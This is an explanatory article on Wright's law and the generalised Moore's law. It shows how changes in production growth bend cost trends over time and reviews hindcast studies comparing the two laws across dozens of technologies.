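# Wright's law and input growth: why technology trends bend over time

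## Two ways to plot technical progress: by year and by cumulative production

Wright's law is the empirical rule that the cost of making one unit of a product falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number ever made doubles. Theodore Paul Wright, an American aeronautical engineer, published it for airplanes in 1936. A rival rule, Moore's law, is named after Gordon Moore, a co-founder of the chip maker Intel, and ties progress to the calendar. In its general form, cost falls by a fixed percentage each year. The two rules can fit the same history about equally well for long stretches, but they diverge when the yearly rate of progress changes. The calendar rule doesn't explain such a change, while under Wright's law an obvious possible explanation is that people began to make the product faster or slower than before.

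### Cost, growth and the logarithmic scale

Both rules need a measure of progress. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) used the cost of one unit, adjusted for inflation so that a general rise in prices does not hide a technical gain. They admit that this measure is crude. A transistor inside a modern chip performs quite differently from the separate transistor of decades ago, yet each counts as one unit. Many of the available data series also record prices instead of costs, and prices include the seller's profit.

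Percentage changes compound. A product that costs $100 and gets 10 percent cheaper every year costs $90 after one year, $81 after two and $72.90 after three. The dollar saving shrinks each year, and the cost halves about every six and a half years. Growth also compounds, so a quantity that grows 7 percent a year doubles in about ten years, and one that grows 41 percent a year doubles in about two.

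On an ordinary chart, where equal distances stand for equal amounts, the falling cost in this example makes a curve that flattens out, which can look like a slowdown. On a logarithmic scale, equal distances stand for equal ratios, so the step from $100 to $90 is as long as the step from $90 to $81. A steady percentage fall therefore appears as a straight line, and a steeper line means a faster percentage fall. A chart of cost by year needs a logarithmic scale only on the cost axis. A chart of cost against cumulative production, meaning all the units made so far, needs logarithmic scales on both axes so that each doubling of production takes up the same width.

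### Wright's airplanes

Wright was director of engineering at the Curtiss-Wright Corporation, an aircraft manufacturer. By his own account, he began studying how cost varied with quantity in 1922. He started with a curve through two or three points and corrected it as more data came in. *Industrial Time Reduction Curves as Tools for Forecasting* (Billon, 1960) quotes this account, but also reports that two later writers gave the credit to Leslie McDill, the commanding officer of McCook Field in Ohio, who never published his findings.

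Wright's 1936 article plotted the cost of an airplane, and the components of that cost, against the airplane's number in the production sequence. On logarithmic scales, the points lay close to a straight line. Labour per airplane fell by about 20 percent with each doubling of cumulative production. Hirschmann (1964), in *Profit from the Learning Curve*, explained that the fourth plane needed 80 percent of the labour of the second, the eighth 80 percent of the fourth, and the hundredth 80 percent of the fiftieth. The same percentage reduction therefore required more airplanes as production grew, from two after the second plane to fifty after the fiftieth.

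Wright's evidence was thin. Mishina notes in *Learning by New Experiences* that one of Wright's series stopped short of 150 airplanes and another short of 40. Wright's reasons for the fall in cost were also mixed. He mentioned workers becoming more proficient and having fewer changes to disconcert them, which sound like learning. But he also mentioned spreading machine set-up time over more units and tooling that let the firm use less skilled labour, which a large order would bring even without learning. Mishina suspects that Wright did not much care whether his horizontal axis stood for experience or for the rate of output. A monthly rate would have been hard to measure anyway, because there were so few airplanes and each took so long to build.

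Wright's rule described the average labour for all airplanes built so far, not the labour for the latest one. Most later work uses the cost of current units, but this difference matters less than it might seem because the two measures can fall at the same rate. In an example from *Cumulative Average Formulation*, part of the US Government Accountability Office's cost guidance, the first 10 units cost $100 each on average, the first 20 cost $90 and the first 40 cost $81. So units 11 to 20 averaged $80, and units 21 to 40 averaged $72. These costs are lower than the running averages, but they also fall by 10 percent from one doubling to the next.

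Wright also found that material and overhead costs declined. Colasuonno (1967), in *An Analysis of Progress Curve Conceptual Advances and Progress Curve Uses*, notes that Wright's curve for total cost changed slope at 100, 1,000 and 10,000 units. The last two points were far beyond the production run of any airplane in his data. Wright's own curve therefore differs from the simple version of the law, in which cost falls by the same percentage with each doubling of production, from the first unit to the last.

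In that clean version, with y for unit cost and x for cumulative production, the law is

y = B × x^(−w)

B is the cost of the first unit, when x = 1. The exponent w, called the Wright exponent, measures how strongly cost responds to experience. A 1 percent rise in cumulative production lowers cost by about w percent. Taking logarithms of both sides gives log y = log B − w log x, a straight line with slope −w called the experience curve.

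Most writers quote the learning rate instead, which is the percentage fall in cost per doubling. Doubling x multiplies cost by 2^(−w), so the learning rate is 1 − 2^(−w). Two examples:

- Wright's airplanes had a learning rate of 20 percent. Then 2^(−w) must equal 0.80, which makes w about 0.32.
- For the B-17 bombers that Boeing built in Seattle during the Second World War, Mishina's simplest fit gives w = 0.472. Then 2^(−0.472) is 0.721, so labour per airplane fell by 27.9 percent per doubling. (Mishina goes on to criticise this fit, but it serves for the conversion.)

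Older texts describe Wright's airplanes as following an "80 percent curve" because each doubling of cumulative production reduced the cost to 80 percent of its previous level. This is a learning rate of 20 percent, not 80 percent. *Wright meets Markowitz* (Way, Lafond and colleagues, 2018) cites an earlier survey of published estimates in which the vast majority of learning rates are between 5 and 40 percent, equivalent to exponents between about 0.07 and 0.7. Minerals and fossil fuels mostly have exponents near zero because their cost has hardly fallen over the long run.

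Wright's original conjecture, as Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer describe it, concerned one model of airplane in one plant. The Boston Consulting Group applied the idea to the whole cost of a product, and in 1966 chose the name "experience curve" to distinguish it from the learning curve for labour. Henderson, in *The Experience Curve*, calls the two "related, but quite different". Researchers now fit the same formula to entire industries, where "cumulative production" means every solar panel or every transistor ever made.

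### Moore's chips

Moore was running the research laboratory at Fairchild Semiconductor when a trade magazine asked him to forecast the next ten years of his industry. The resulting article, *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965), starts from a trade-off. Putting more components on one chip makes each component cheaper, until so many chips come out defective that the cost per component rises again. In 1965 that cost was lowest at about 50 components per chip. That number had roughly doubled every year, and Moore extrapolated the trend to 65,000 components in 1975. He also expected the manufacturing cost per component to drop to a tenth of its 1965 level by 1970, a fall of about 37 percent a year.

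Ten years later the trend had held, and Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, broke it into its sources to see how long it could continue. Between 1959 and 1975 the number of components on the most complex chips had grown about 65,000-fold, or sixteen doublings in sixteen years. Larger chips accounted for a factor of 20 and finer lines for a factor of 32. Moore attributed the remaining factor of about 100 to "device and circuit cleverness", chiefly removing wasted space between components. By 1975 little wasted space remained, and he allowed for only one more factor of four from this source. At their past pace, larger chips and finer lines alone would double the number of components about every 1.7 years. Moore predicted that by the end of the decade the rate would slow to a doubling every two years.

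The slowdown came sooner than that. Moore had expected a new type of memory chip to keep the yearly doubling going for a while, but stray radiation from the packaging erased its data. Moore (2006) recalls in *Moore's Law at 40* that "the slope changed right away".

Neither forecast was a law about technology in general, and the 1965 line tracked the number of components, with cost following from it. Over the years, Moore writes, people attached his name to almost anything that makes a straight line on paper with one logarithmic axis. Nagy and colleagues gave this wider usage a formula. With t for time in years, the generalised Moore's law is

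y = B × e^(−mt)

where B is now the cost at the starting date, e is the base of natural logarithms (about 2.718) and m is the yearly rate of decline. A fall of 10 percent a year corresponds to an m of about 0.105. In their data the rule holds well beyond electronics: beer production and offshore gas pipelines follow it too, only more slowly.

This formula does not include production, research or money. Taken literally, it implies that progress is "inexorable", the word Nagy and colleagues use, because cost depends only on the date. But Moore called his own law "really about economics", and described an industry that came to recognise the pace and then worked deliberately to keep it.

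### Bends and jumps

A time trend plots cost or performance by year, usually on a logarithmic vertical axis. It can depart from its old line in two ways that are easy to confuse. A jump is a single change in level, after which the old slope resumes. For example, if a government abolishes a tariff on a component, the product gets cheaper once. A bend is a lasting change in slope, like the one in Moore's chip trend after 1975.

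The product in the earlier example starts at $100 and gets 10 percent cheaper every year. In one case, there is also a one-time price cut of 20 percent in year 6. In the other, the product gets 20 percent cheaper, instead of 10, every year from year 6 on.

| Year | No change | Jump in year 6 | Bend after year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $59.0 | $59.0 | $59.0 |
| 6 | $53.1 | $42.5 | $47.2 |
| 7 | $47.8 | $38.3 | $37.8 |
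| 10 | $34.9 | $27.9 | $19.3 |
| 15 | $20.6 | $16.5 | $6.3 |

In year 7 the costs after the jump and after the bend differ by about fifty cents, so with the noise in real data nobody could tell from that year's cost alone which had happened. By year 15 the cost after the jump is more than two and a half times the cost after the bend, because the jump keeps the cost 20 percent below its old path while the bend takes it further below that path every year.

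### What a bend leaves open

Moore's retrospective describes two bends in the trend, with different causes. The slowdown after 1975 was technical, since one source of improvement had run out. Later, on his account, components began to shrink faster because companies pushed harder. Chip makers had been introducing a new generation of manufacturing process about every three years. Once they recognised the pattern, Moore writes, they moved to every two years to get ahead of the competition. He gives no figures for the cost of this extra effort, so his account does not show whether a given amount of effort still produced as much progress as before.

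For most bends, it is similarly unclear whether the technology became easier to improve or people simply made or spent more. Finding out requires separating the input, which may be production, research effort, money or computing power, from the technical returns, which are how much progress a given proportional increase in that input produces.

The bend in the table could come from faster growth in production or from a higher learning rate. Suppose the product has a learning rate of 20 percent. If cumulative production doubles every two years, cost falls a little over 10 percent a year. If production then starts to double every year, cost falls 20 percent a year, although each doubling still cuts cost by the same 20 percent. Cost would also fall 20 percent a year if production kept doubling every two years but the learning rate rose from 20 to 36 percent. The two cost histories look identical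 when plotted by year, but when they are plotted against cumulative production, the first is still a straight line and the second bends.

There is little to learn from comparing the two plots unless the growth rate of production changes. Sahal first pointed out that both plots are straight when production grows at a steady rate. In forecasts for 62 technologies, Nagy and colleagues found that Wright's law performed only slightly better than Moore's.

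Forecasters need to know what caused the bend because the cause determines how long it will last. Cumulative production that doubles every year grows a thousandfold in ten years, and few markets are large enough for that. If cumulative production in the example doubles every year for only five years, then returns to doubling every two years, the cost in year 15 would be about $11. A forecaster who thought the bend was a lasting improvement in the technology would expect about $6. The actual cost would be higher because the yearly fall would return to a little over 10 percent as soon as production growth slowed.

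## How a change in production growth bends a time trend

A few lines of algebra show why steady growth makes both plots straight. The same algebra, extended to changing growth, gives the size of the bend and how many years it takes to appear.

### Eliminating time

Devendra Sahal, a political scientist according to Scientific American's *Moore's Law Found to Apply Beyond Transistors*, made the argument in 1979. Suppose that cost falls at a steady yearly rate m and cumulative production grows at a steady yearly rate g:

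y = B × e^(−mt)

x = A × e^(gt)

Here A is cumulative production at the starting date. Because x always rises, it can serve as a clock. The second equation gives the date as t = ln(x/A)/g, and putting that date into the first equation removes time altogether:

y = B × (x/A)^(−m/g)

This is Wright's law with exponent w = m/g, a result known as Sahal's identity. The derivation requires no assumption about learning. Any steadily falling cost gives a straight experience curve when plotted against any steadily growing production total, even if the two are unrelated. Ferioli and van der Zwaan (2009) reached the same equivalence for energy technologies in *Learning in Times of Change*.

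Real data fit the identity well. Nagy and colleagues measured w directly for each of their 62 technologies and found it close to m/g. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, repeated the check on 51 products with a different statistical method. In their data, solar panel prices fell 12.1 percent a year while cumulative production grew 31.8 percent a year. The ratio is 0.38, and so is the exponent they measured directly. For transistors the ratio is 0.86 and the exponent 0.85. The match is worse for wind turbines, with a ratio of 0.11 and an exponent of 0.07, but their cumulative production grew very unevenly.

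Read backwards, the identity becomes

m = w × g

For a product with Wright's own exponent of 0.32, a learning rate of about 20 percent, cost falls 3.2 percent a year if cumulative production grows 10 percent a year, and 11.2 percent a year if it grows 35 percent a year. The yearly rate of progress more than triples even though the exponent is the same. These are continuous rates, like the m in the generalised Moore's law, so growth of 35 percent means a rise of about 42 percent from one year to the next.

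This backward reading assumes that w stays constant when g changes, which doesn't follow from the algebra. Someone who believes in the calendar rule would hold m fixed instead. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) takes this view. It describes Moore's law as "fundamental over the long-term" and independent of measures of effort such as the number of patents, and uses Sahal's equivalence to explain why Wright's law seems to work too. On this view, when production growth rises from 10 to 35 percent, cost keeps falling at 3.2 percent a year and the measured exponent drops from 0.32 to 0.09.

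A fixed m can also fit long histories poorly. *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2011) tested six trends in the storage, transmission and processing of information, five of them going back to the nineteenth century, and rejected a steady exponential for all six. These trends do bend, but this test alone can't show whether production contributed.

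### Why the bend takes years

Sahal's identity describes a product whose production has grown at a steady rate for a long time. For the years just after a change in that rate, Wright's law has to be written in terms of yearly changes, the form Lafond and colleagues estimate. Taking logarithms of the law and differentiating with respect to time shows that cost falls at a rate of w times the current growth rate of cumulative production.

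That growth rate is simply annual production divided by cumulative production. A factory that has made 1,000 units so far and is now making 100 a year is adding to its total at 10 percent a year. Writing q for annual production and z for the ratio q/x gives

m = w × z

Two products with the same exponent can therefore improve at different yearly rates if one is newer. In *The Experience Curve—Reviewed (Part II)*, Henderson describes a factory where the costs of parts for colour and monochrome televisions improved at strikingly different rates, although the same workers made both with the same processes. The Boston Consulting Group attributed the difference to each type of part moving down its own cost curve.

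A company can change the growth of its annual production almost overnight, but z responds slowly because the denominator contains everything made in the past. From here on, let g be the growth rate of annual production. Growth in q pushes z up at the rate g, and growth in x pulls it down at the rate z, so

dz/dt = z × (g − z)

The growth rate z rises when it is below g and falls when it is above g, so it settles at g. Annual and cumulative production then grow at the same rate, and Sahal's identity holds again.

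In the worked example, annual production has long grown 10 percent a year, so z is 10 percent and cost is falling 3.2 percent a year. Growth then jumps to 35 percent and stays there, and the rate of cost decline gradually approaches 11.2 percent a year. After one year it has reached only 4.1 percent. It passes 7.2 percent, halfway between the old and new rates, after 4.3 years, and reaches 10.4 percent after ten years.

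The equation also has an exact solution for the level of cost. If z₀ is the ratio at the moment of the change and y₀ the cost at that moment, then t years later

y = y₀ × [1 + (z₀/g) × (e^(gt) − 1)]^(−w)

*Limits to green growth and the dynamics of innovation* (Pueyo, 2019) derives a longer version of this formula, with a physical floor under cost, to study whether efficiency can improve faster than an economy grows. For a product that costs $100 on the day of the change, the short version gives a cost of $48 ten years later, compared with $73 without the change. A forecaster who applied the full 11.2 percent from the first day would have predicted $33. In the long run, the actual cost falls at the same percentage rate as that forecast but stays about 49 percent above it.

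The delay makes it easy to misdate the cause of a bend. Suppose an analyst draws one straight line through the early part of the cost trend and another through the late part, and dates the bend to where they cross. In this example, the lines cross five years after production growth changed, so the analyst would look for the cause in the wrong year.

A slowdown shows up sooner than a speed-up of the same size. If growth drops from a long-standing 35 percent back to 10 percent, the rate of cost decline falls by more than two percentage points in the first year, but it rose by less than one point in the first year of the acceleration. Half the slowdown is complete after two and a half years. The response is faster because of the factor z at the front of the equation. Just before a slowdown, annual production is large relative to the accumulated total, so the ratio can change quickly.

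Cumulative production smooths out ordinary ups and downs in annual production in the same way. Lafond and colleagues derived a formula for how much of the year-to-year fluctuation in production growth carries over into the growth of cumulative production. Measured by the standard deviation, a little over a fifth carries over for a product growing at 10 percent a year, and about two fifths for one growing at 35 percent. A single boom year barely shows in cumulative production, so it often looks like a smooth exponential even when annual production doesn't.

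### A step, a plateau and a decline

Production can change in ways other than a lasting rise in its growth rate. The table gives the yearly rate of cost decline for four cases, all with an exponent of 0.32. In the second case, annual production suddenly doubles and then keeps growing at the old 10 percent. In the third, it stops growing after a long period of 35 percent growth, and in the fourth, it starts to shrink by 10 percent a year.

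| Years after the change | Growth rises from 10% to 35% | Production doubles once, growth stays at 10% | Growth falls from 35% to zero | Growth of 35% turns into a 10% yearly decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just before | 3.2% | 3.2% | 11.2% | 11.2% |
| 1 | 4.1% | 5.8% | 8.3% | 7.6% |
| 5 | 7.8% | 4.6% | 4.1% | 2.9% |
| 10 | 10.4% | 3.9% | 2.5% | 1.3% |
| 20 | 11.2% | 3.4% | 1.4% | 0.4% |

The one-time doubling immediately raises the rate of cost decline to 6.4 percent, and the extra speed then fades. Cumulative production ends up at twice what it would otherwise have been, which is one extra doubling, so cost ends up permanently 20 percent below its old path. After ten years it is about 14 percent below. This is a jump in the sense used earlier, but spread over decades. For the first few years it looks more like a bend than the real bend in the first column does, because cost falls faster.

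When annual production goes flat, costs keep falling, but each doubling of cumulative production takes twice as long as the one before. In the example, the first doubling takes 2.9 years, the second 5.7 and the third 11.4. Way and colleagues note that learning becomes negligible once new production is small compared with what already exists. One more year's output lowers cost by about w × q/x, so when q/x is small, cost falls little even if the learning rate is high. A saturated market can therefore make a technology appear to have little room left to improve.

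Slowing production growth matters for forecasts of solar power. Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, estimate that at current exponential rates of deployment, solar and wind would supply all useful energy by around 2036, so growth has to slow before then. If the cost of solar electricity follows its past time trend, it reaches about $8 per megawatt-hour in 2050. They get $12 to $15 using Wright's law with plausible scenarios for slower deployment. They consider the difference small next to the uncertainty of either forecast.

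Shrinking production limits the total that will ever be made. In the last column, all production after the decline begins totals 3.5 times what had been made before it, so cumulative production can never exceed 4.5 times its level at the turning point. Cost can therefore never fall more than 38 percent below its level at that point. The time trend flattens almost completely, though cost never rises.

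That last feature depends on Nagy and colleagues' explicit assumption that knowledge accumulates without loss. They could hardly test this, because annual production rarely falls much in their data. Production did fall in some wartime factories. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, describe an armoured car that Ford began building in May 1943. Monthly output peaked at 400 that September, dropped steeply by the following spring and never fully recovered, but labour hours per car kept falling more or less continuously. Mishina found, however, that productivity at Boeing's B-17 plant in Seattle stopped growing when the company scaled production down.

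### Progress from outside the industry

So far all progress has come from the product's own production. But a manufacturer may also benefit from cheaper steel, better computers or a discovery in a university laboratory, and would do so even if its output never grew. Nordhaus (2009), in *The Perils of the Learning Model For Modeling Endogenous Technological Change*, adds a term for this, an exogenous trend that lowers cost at a yearly rate h. In the notation used here, the rate of cost decline becomes

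m = h + w × z

Nordhaus defines h as a residual that covers every source of falling cost except learning from cumulative production, so it includes economies of scale and the returns to research. Some of these sources depend on decisions inside the industry, so "exogenous" progress can still require investment.

Leaving out the exogenous trend h can produce strange learning rates. In the data of Lafond and colleagues, the cost of isopropyl alcohol fell 3.9 percent a year while cumulative production grew only 2.3 percent a year. Their exponent is 1.68, which would mean that each doubling of cumulative production cuts cost by 69 percent. They warn that their method of estimating early production pushes up the exponents of slow-growing products. An exponent of 0.32 combined with an exogenous trend of about 3.2 percent a year would give the same yearly fall, and seems much more plausible for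 a chemical industry.

As long as growth is steady, we cannot tell these two accounts apart from data on cost and production, however much we have, because w × z is then constant and we can estimate only its sum with h. In practice growth is never perfectly steady, so a statistical program will still return an answer, but it may be unreasonable. Nordhaus estimated the exponent using productivity in American business from 1948 to 2007. It was 0.28 with cumulative output as the only explanatory variable, but rose to 2.15 when he added a time trend, which he calls implausible.

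With the extra term, a bend can have three sources: a change in the growth of the input, a change in the technical returns to it, and a change in the exogenous trend. The total divides exactly if the averages of the values before and after the change serve as weights:

change in m = (average w × change in z) + (average z × change in w) + change in h

Suppose cumulative production used to grow 10 percent a year, with an exponent of 0.32 and an exogenous trend of 1 percent, so cost fell 4.2 percent a year. Later, cumulative production grows 30 percent a year, the exponent is 0.36 and the exogenous trend is 1.5 percent, so cost falls 12.3 percent a year. Of the 8.1 percentage points of acceleration, faster production growth accounts for 6.8, the higher exponent for 0.8 and the exogenous trend for 0.5. The first two figures each multiply the change in one factor by the average of the other. Using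 averages is a convention for dividing their joint effect, which arises because a higher exponent lowers cost more when production grows faster.

### Replotting against cumulative production

The cost history alone isn't enough to make this split. If production data are also available, the simplest first step is to plot the same costs against cumulative production and see whether the bend is still there.

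If Wright's law holds with a constant exponent and there is no exogenous trend, the new plot is straight whatever happened to production. All four cases in the table fall on a single line with a slope of −0.32, and differ only in how fast they travel along it. Ford's armoured car passes this test, with points close to a straight line through the rise and collapse of output. A curve that stays straight through a bend in the time trend therefore points to a change in input growth. If the curve bends as well, either the returns changed or the plot leaves something out. (The name "experience curve" covers bent plots as well as straight ones here, as it does in *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010).)

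The exogenous trend is one of the things that may be missing, and leaving it out can make returns to experience appear to fall when production growth speeds up. The steepness of the experience curve at any point is m/z, which equals w + h/z. In the earlier jump in production growth from 10 to 35 percent, if w stays at 0.32 and there is an exogenous trend of 1 percent a year, the steepness drifts from 0.42 down to 0.35, as if the learning rate had fallen from 25 to 21 percent. The returns have not changed, but the industry now passes through each doubling in less time, so less outside progress arrives per doubling. A slowdown in production growth makes returns appear to improve.

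A cost trend can also bend when a product's parts get cheaper at different rates. Baumgärtner and Farmer find that the cost of wind turbines has fallen about 4 percent a year since 1980, while the other costs of building a wind farm, such as installation and permits, have shown no lasting decline. If half of a product's initial cost is for a part with a 20 percent learning rate and half is for a part that never gets cheaper, the first doubling of production cuts the total cost by 10 percent, the second by 8.9 percent and the sixth by 4.9 percent. Each part's learning rate stays constant, but the product's learning rate falls because the improving part becomes a smaller share of the total cost.

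Other bends come from incomplete records. Records often start years after production did, and adding up only the recorded units understates early experience. Suppose 100 units already exist when the records begin, and the next two years bring 10 and 11 more. In the second year the recorded total more than doubles, from 10 to 21, while the true total rises by a tenth. Cost barely changes, so the curve of cost against the recorded total starts out too flat and steepens later. Lafond and colleagues correct for this by estimating earlier production as the first recorded year's production divided by the average growth rate of production, which gives the correct 100 in this example. The correction assumes that earlier growth was similar, and the estimate gets very large when production grows slowly.

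In Henderson's semiconductor data, some prices fell by a steady 25 percent or so with each doubling of the industry's accumulated volume. Others stayed constant in current dollars for long periods and then began a steep decline. This bend may reflect a change in the sellers' profit margins, with no change in what the chips cost to make.

A straight experience curve is limited evidence too, because it can't establish whether more production lowers costs or lower costs raise production by increasing demand. Clancy, in the newsletter *What's New Under the Sun*, constructs a hypothetical industry where only outside progress lowers costs and buyers respond by buying more, and its experience curve is as straight as Wright's.

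A straight line also doesn't identify the right input. *Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance*, a study of 28 areas of technology, found that Sahal's identity also works with patents in place of cumulative production, and with revenue in the case of computer chips. This follows from the algebra, because any input that grows steadily gives a straight line. Research spending would work equally well if it grew steadily. We can tell the candidate inputs apart only if their growth rates change at different times or by different amounts. The plots against the wrong inputs should then bend.

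Even a genuine change in production growth may be hard to learn from, because prices vary so much from year to year. In the worked example, cost falls an average of 5.5 percent a year over the first five years after production growth jumps, compared with 3.2 percent before, a difference of 2.3 percentage points. In the data of Lafond and colleagues, yearly changes in solar panel prices have a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points. If that noise is independent from year to year, a five-year average has a standard error of nearly 7 points, about three times the difference. A few years of data on one product after a change in growth will therefore rarely show whether w or m was the stable number, which is why researchers pool forecasts for dozens of technologies.

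## Which law forecasts better: tests on past data

Researchers usually pool dozens of technologies by making hindcasts, which are forecasts that use only the data available at some past date. They can score these immediately against what happened. Hindcasting is a harder test than fitting a line to old data, because a law with enough adjustable parameters can fit any history and still forecast badly.

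### Six laws and 62 technologies

Nagy and colleagues tested six laws from the earlier literature by hindcasting. In the table, t is the date, x is cumulative production including the current year, q is annual production, and the other letters are constants estimated separately for each technology.

| Law | What cost depends on | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Moore (generalised) | The date | log y = b − mt |
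| Wright | Cumulative production | log y = b − w log x |
| Lagged Wright | Cumulative production up to the year before | log y = b − w log(x − q) |
| Goddard | Annual production | log y = b − s log q |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | Annual production and earlier cumulative production | log y = b − s log q − w log(x − q) |
| Nordhaus | The date and cumulative production | log y = b − ht − w log x |

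Goddard's law, from 1982, attributes progress purely to economies of scale. Under this law, each unit gets cheaper as yearly output grows, regardless of how many units the industry made in the past.

Nagy and colleagues collected every series they could find with at least ten consecutive years of both production and cost (or price), as long as the unit stayed the same throughout. This gave them 62 series of 10 to 39 years, covering chemicals, computer hardware, energy and some other products. For each series, they started from a past year, fitted each law to the earlier data, forecast all the later years, then moved forward a year and repeated the process. They scored the errors in logarithms, so a forecast of twice the true cost counts as badly as a forecast of half.

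The Nordhaus law was ruled out early because it fitted past data well but produced large and erratic forecast errors. This is a sign of overfitting, in which a formula captures the noise in the data as well as the pattern. Nagy and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty, described earlier, of separating learning from an exogenous trend.

The other five laws produced 37,745 errors, or 7,549 each. These errors are far from independent, because one odd year affects every forecast made from it or for it. Nagy and colleagues therefore fitted a statistical model that allows for this and for some technologies being harder to forecast than others. In this model, the square root of the logarithmic error starts between 0.16 and 0.19 and grows by about 0.025 a year for all five laws. In terms of cost, a typical forecast is off by a factor of about 1.5 after ten years and nearly 3 after twenty,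 so cost forecasts worsen faster than the 2.5 percent a year that Nagy and colleagues describe.

Wright's law forecast best overall. The errors of Moore's law grew slightly faster with the forecasting horizon, though the difference was only borderline statistically significant. The law of Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen did significantly worse than Wright's at long horizons, probably because its extra constant makes it prone to overfitting. But all these gaps are small. Differences between technologies were about ten times as large as differences between laws, and some products, such as beer, were easy to forecast whichever law was used.

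### Scale or learning?

Goddard's law, which uses annual production, had slightly but significantly larger errors than all the other laws at short horizons. Nagy and colleagues concluded that there must be some learning in addition to economies of scale, because annual production forecasts worse than cumulative production. They also concluded that economies of scale must be important, because the difference is small.

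Neither conclusion is very secure. Moore's law also beat Goddard's at short horizons, and it uses no production data. Annual production is erratic, and if costs don't follow every jump, any smooth series will forecast better, even the calendar year. That would handicap Goddard's law even if producers learned nothing from experience. Its respectable score at longer horizons is also uninformative. Once growth has been steady for a while, annual and cumulative production grow at the same rate, so Goddard's and Wright's laws make the same forecast.

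If annual production fell, costs would go back up under Goddard's law but not under Wright's. Nagy and colleagues point out that such falls would make a better test of the two laws, but their data contain few of them.

### Why the two main forecasts nearly coincide

Lafond and colleagues repeated the comparison with a different statistical model. Nagy and colleagues had drawn a line through all the past data and read the forecast off that line, even when the latest price was far away from it. Lafond and colleagues start from the latest price and forecast only the change:

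change in log cost = −w × (change in log cumulative production) + noise

In this version, a price shock permanently changes the level of cost instead of fading. They estimated w from just five yearly changes at a time, which let them make many forecasts from short series. They forecast up to twenty years ahead. Their 51 products overlap heavily with the earlier 62, but they removed near-duplicate series.

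They also worked out how large the errors should be if the laws are true. For Moore's law, with n yearly changes to estimate from, the expected squared error in log cost τ years ahead is

K² × (τ + τ²/n)

K is the standard deviation of the yearly noise. The first term in the brackets comes from future shocks, which add up year by year. The second comes from error in the estimated rate of decline. This error repeats every year in the same direction, so its total grows in proportion to τ and the square of that total to τ². When the rate is estimated from five yearly changes, the two terms are equal for a forecast five years ahead, and the second is four times the first for a forecast twenty years ahead.

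For Wright's law the formula is

K² × [τ + (τ²/n) × F²/(P² + V)]

Here K measures the noise that remains after accounting for production, P and F are the average past and future growth rates of cumulative production, and V is the variance of its past growth. If growth is perfectly steady, F equals P, V is zero and the formula becomes the one for Moore's law. If past growth was uneven, V is larger and the expected error is smaller, because a forecaster who has seen how costs respond to both fast and slow growth can estimate the exponent better.

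The ratio F²/P² matters when a trend bends. If production growth doubles, the squared error from misjudging the exponent quadruples. A Wright's law forecast is then less certain than it was under steady growth, even if the law holds exactly. A Moore's law forecast would miss for a different reason, because it would extrapolate the old rate of decline.

In practice, V is tiny for most products because cumulative production smooths out fluctuations in annual production. For ethylene, a basic industrial chemical, growth in cumulative production averaged 11.4 percent with a standard deviation of only 0.5 percentage points, compared with 5.4 points for growth in annual production. This variation makes the second term in the brackets only 0.2 percent smaller than under steady growth. Even for solar panels, whose growth varied much more, the term is only 15 percent smaller.

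A Wright forecast for ethylene is therefore nearly the same as a calendar forecast. Across all the products, Lafond and colleagues found that the two laws' errors almost always had the same sign and a similar size. Wright's law was slightly more accurate at the longest horizons, but few forecasts reached that far, so the researchers put little weight on the difference.

In their data, the laws ought to differ for nine of the 51 products, those whose growth in cumulative production had a standard deviation above 10 percentage points. Wright's law leaves less of the yearly change in cost unexplained for five of the nine (transistors, memory chips, titanium sponge, solar panels and magnesium), and Moore's law leaves less for the other four (hard disks, laser diodes, polystyrene and wind turbines). Most of the gaps are small. Wright's law has its clearest advantage for titanium sponge, with unexplained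 changes of 7.5 points against 9.9 for Moore's law, and its clearest disadvantage for hard disks, with 36.4 against 31.4. Wright's law therefore did not clearly fit better even on the products that gave it its best chance, though these are fits, not forecasts, and nine products are too few to settle much.

### An earlier test that favoured Wright's law

One older study favored experience curves much more strongly. Alberth (2007), in *Forecasting technology costs via the Learning Curve*, tested them on 12 technologies, including gas turbines, nuclear plants, solar panels, Brazilian ethanol, memory chips and the Ford Model T. According to Lafond and colleagues, the 2008 journal version found the experience curve "vastly superior" to a time trend.

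Alberth measured the forecasting horizon in doublings of cumulative production instead of years. Alberth fitted a line to the first two data points, forecast the price after one to six further doublings, then added the next point and repeated the process. One doubling typically took two to six years. For forecasts one doubling ahead, the average error in the logarithm of price was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The errors were still roughly symmetric at three doublings.

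A forecast that is unbiased in logarithms is still too low on average in money. If the forecast is $100 and the true cost is equally likely to be $50 or $200, the errors cancel in logarithms, but the average cost is $125. Someone who used such forecasts to budget for subsidising a new technology until it can compete would, on average, spend more than planned. Alberth found that forecasts of the total subsidy needed for Brazilian ethanol were wrong by a factor of ten or more until about 70 percent of the money had been spent.

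Forecasts can also be unbiased without being very useful. For combined-cycle gas turbines, forecasts two doublings ahead ranged from 18 percent too low to 10 percent too high. These errors are large compared with the fall in cost, which was only 22 percent over the whole sixteen years of data.

Alberth's strong conclusion is probably due in part to the choice of technologies. All 12 had achieved some success, and Alberth preferred ones that were still growing. Counting in doublings also gives the fastest-growing products most of the weight in long-range forecasts. Memory chips went through more than twenty doublings and nuclear plants through two, and only four technologies contributed forecasts six doublings ahead. With so few technologies, one or two can determine the result. The larger studies by Nagy and Lafond and their colleagues are better evidence on the average technology, and both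 found nearly a tie.

Alberth also found that experience curves themselves can bend. The curve for ethanol got steeper over time, and the curve for solar panels got flatter. Giving more weight to recent data helped in both cases, but across the whole set of technologies it made forecasts over three or more doublings more scattered. Alberth could not tell from the available data whether the flattening for solar was permanent or a temporary stagnation.

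### Wright's law gets the true production figures

All these hindcasts give Wright's law an advantage. It forecasts cost from cumulative production, and the researchers supplied the production that actually followed, whereas Moore's law needs only the date. Lafond and colleagues say that they treat future production as known, and they regard the comparison as difficult for this reason. The advantage is small when growth is steady, since anyone could have extrapolated production, but large when growth changes.

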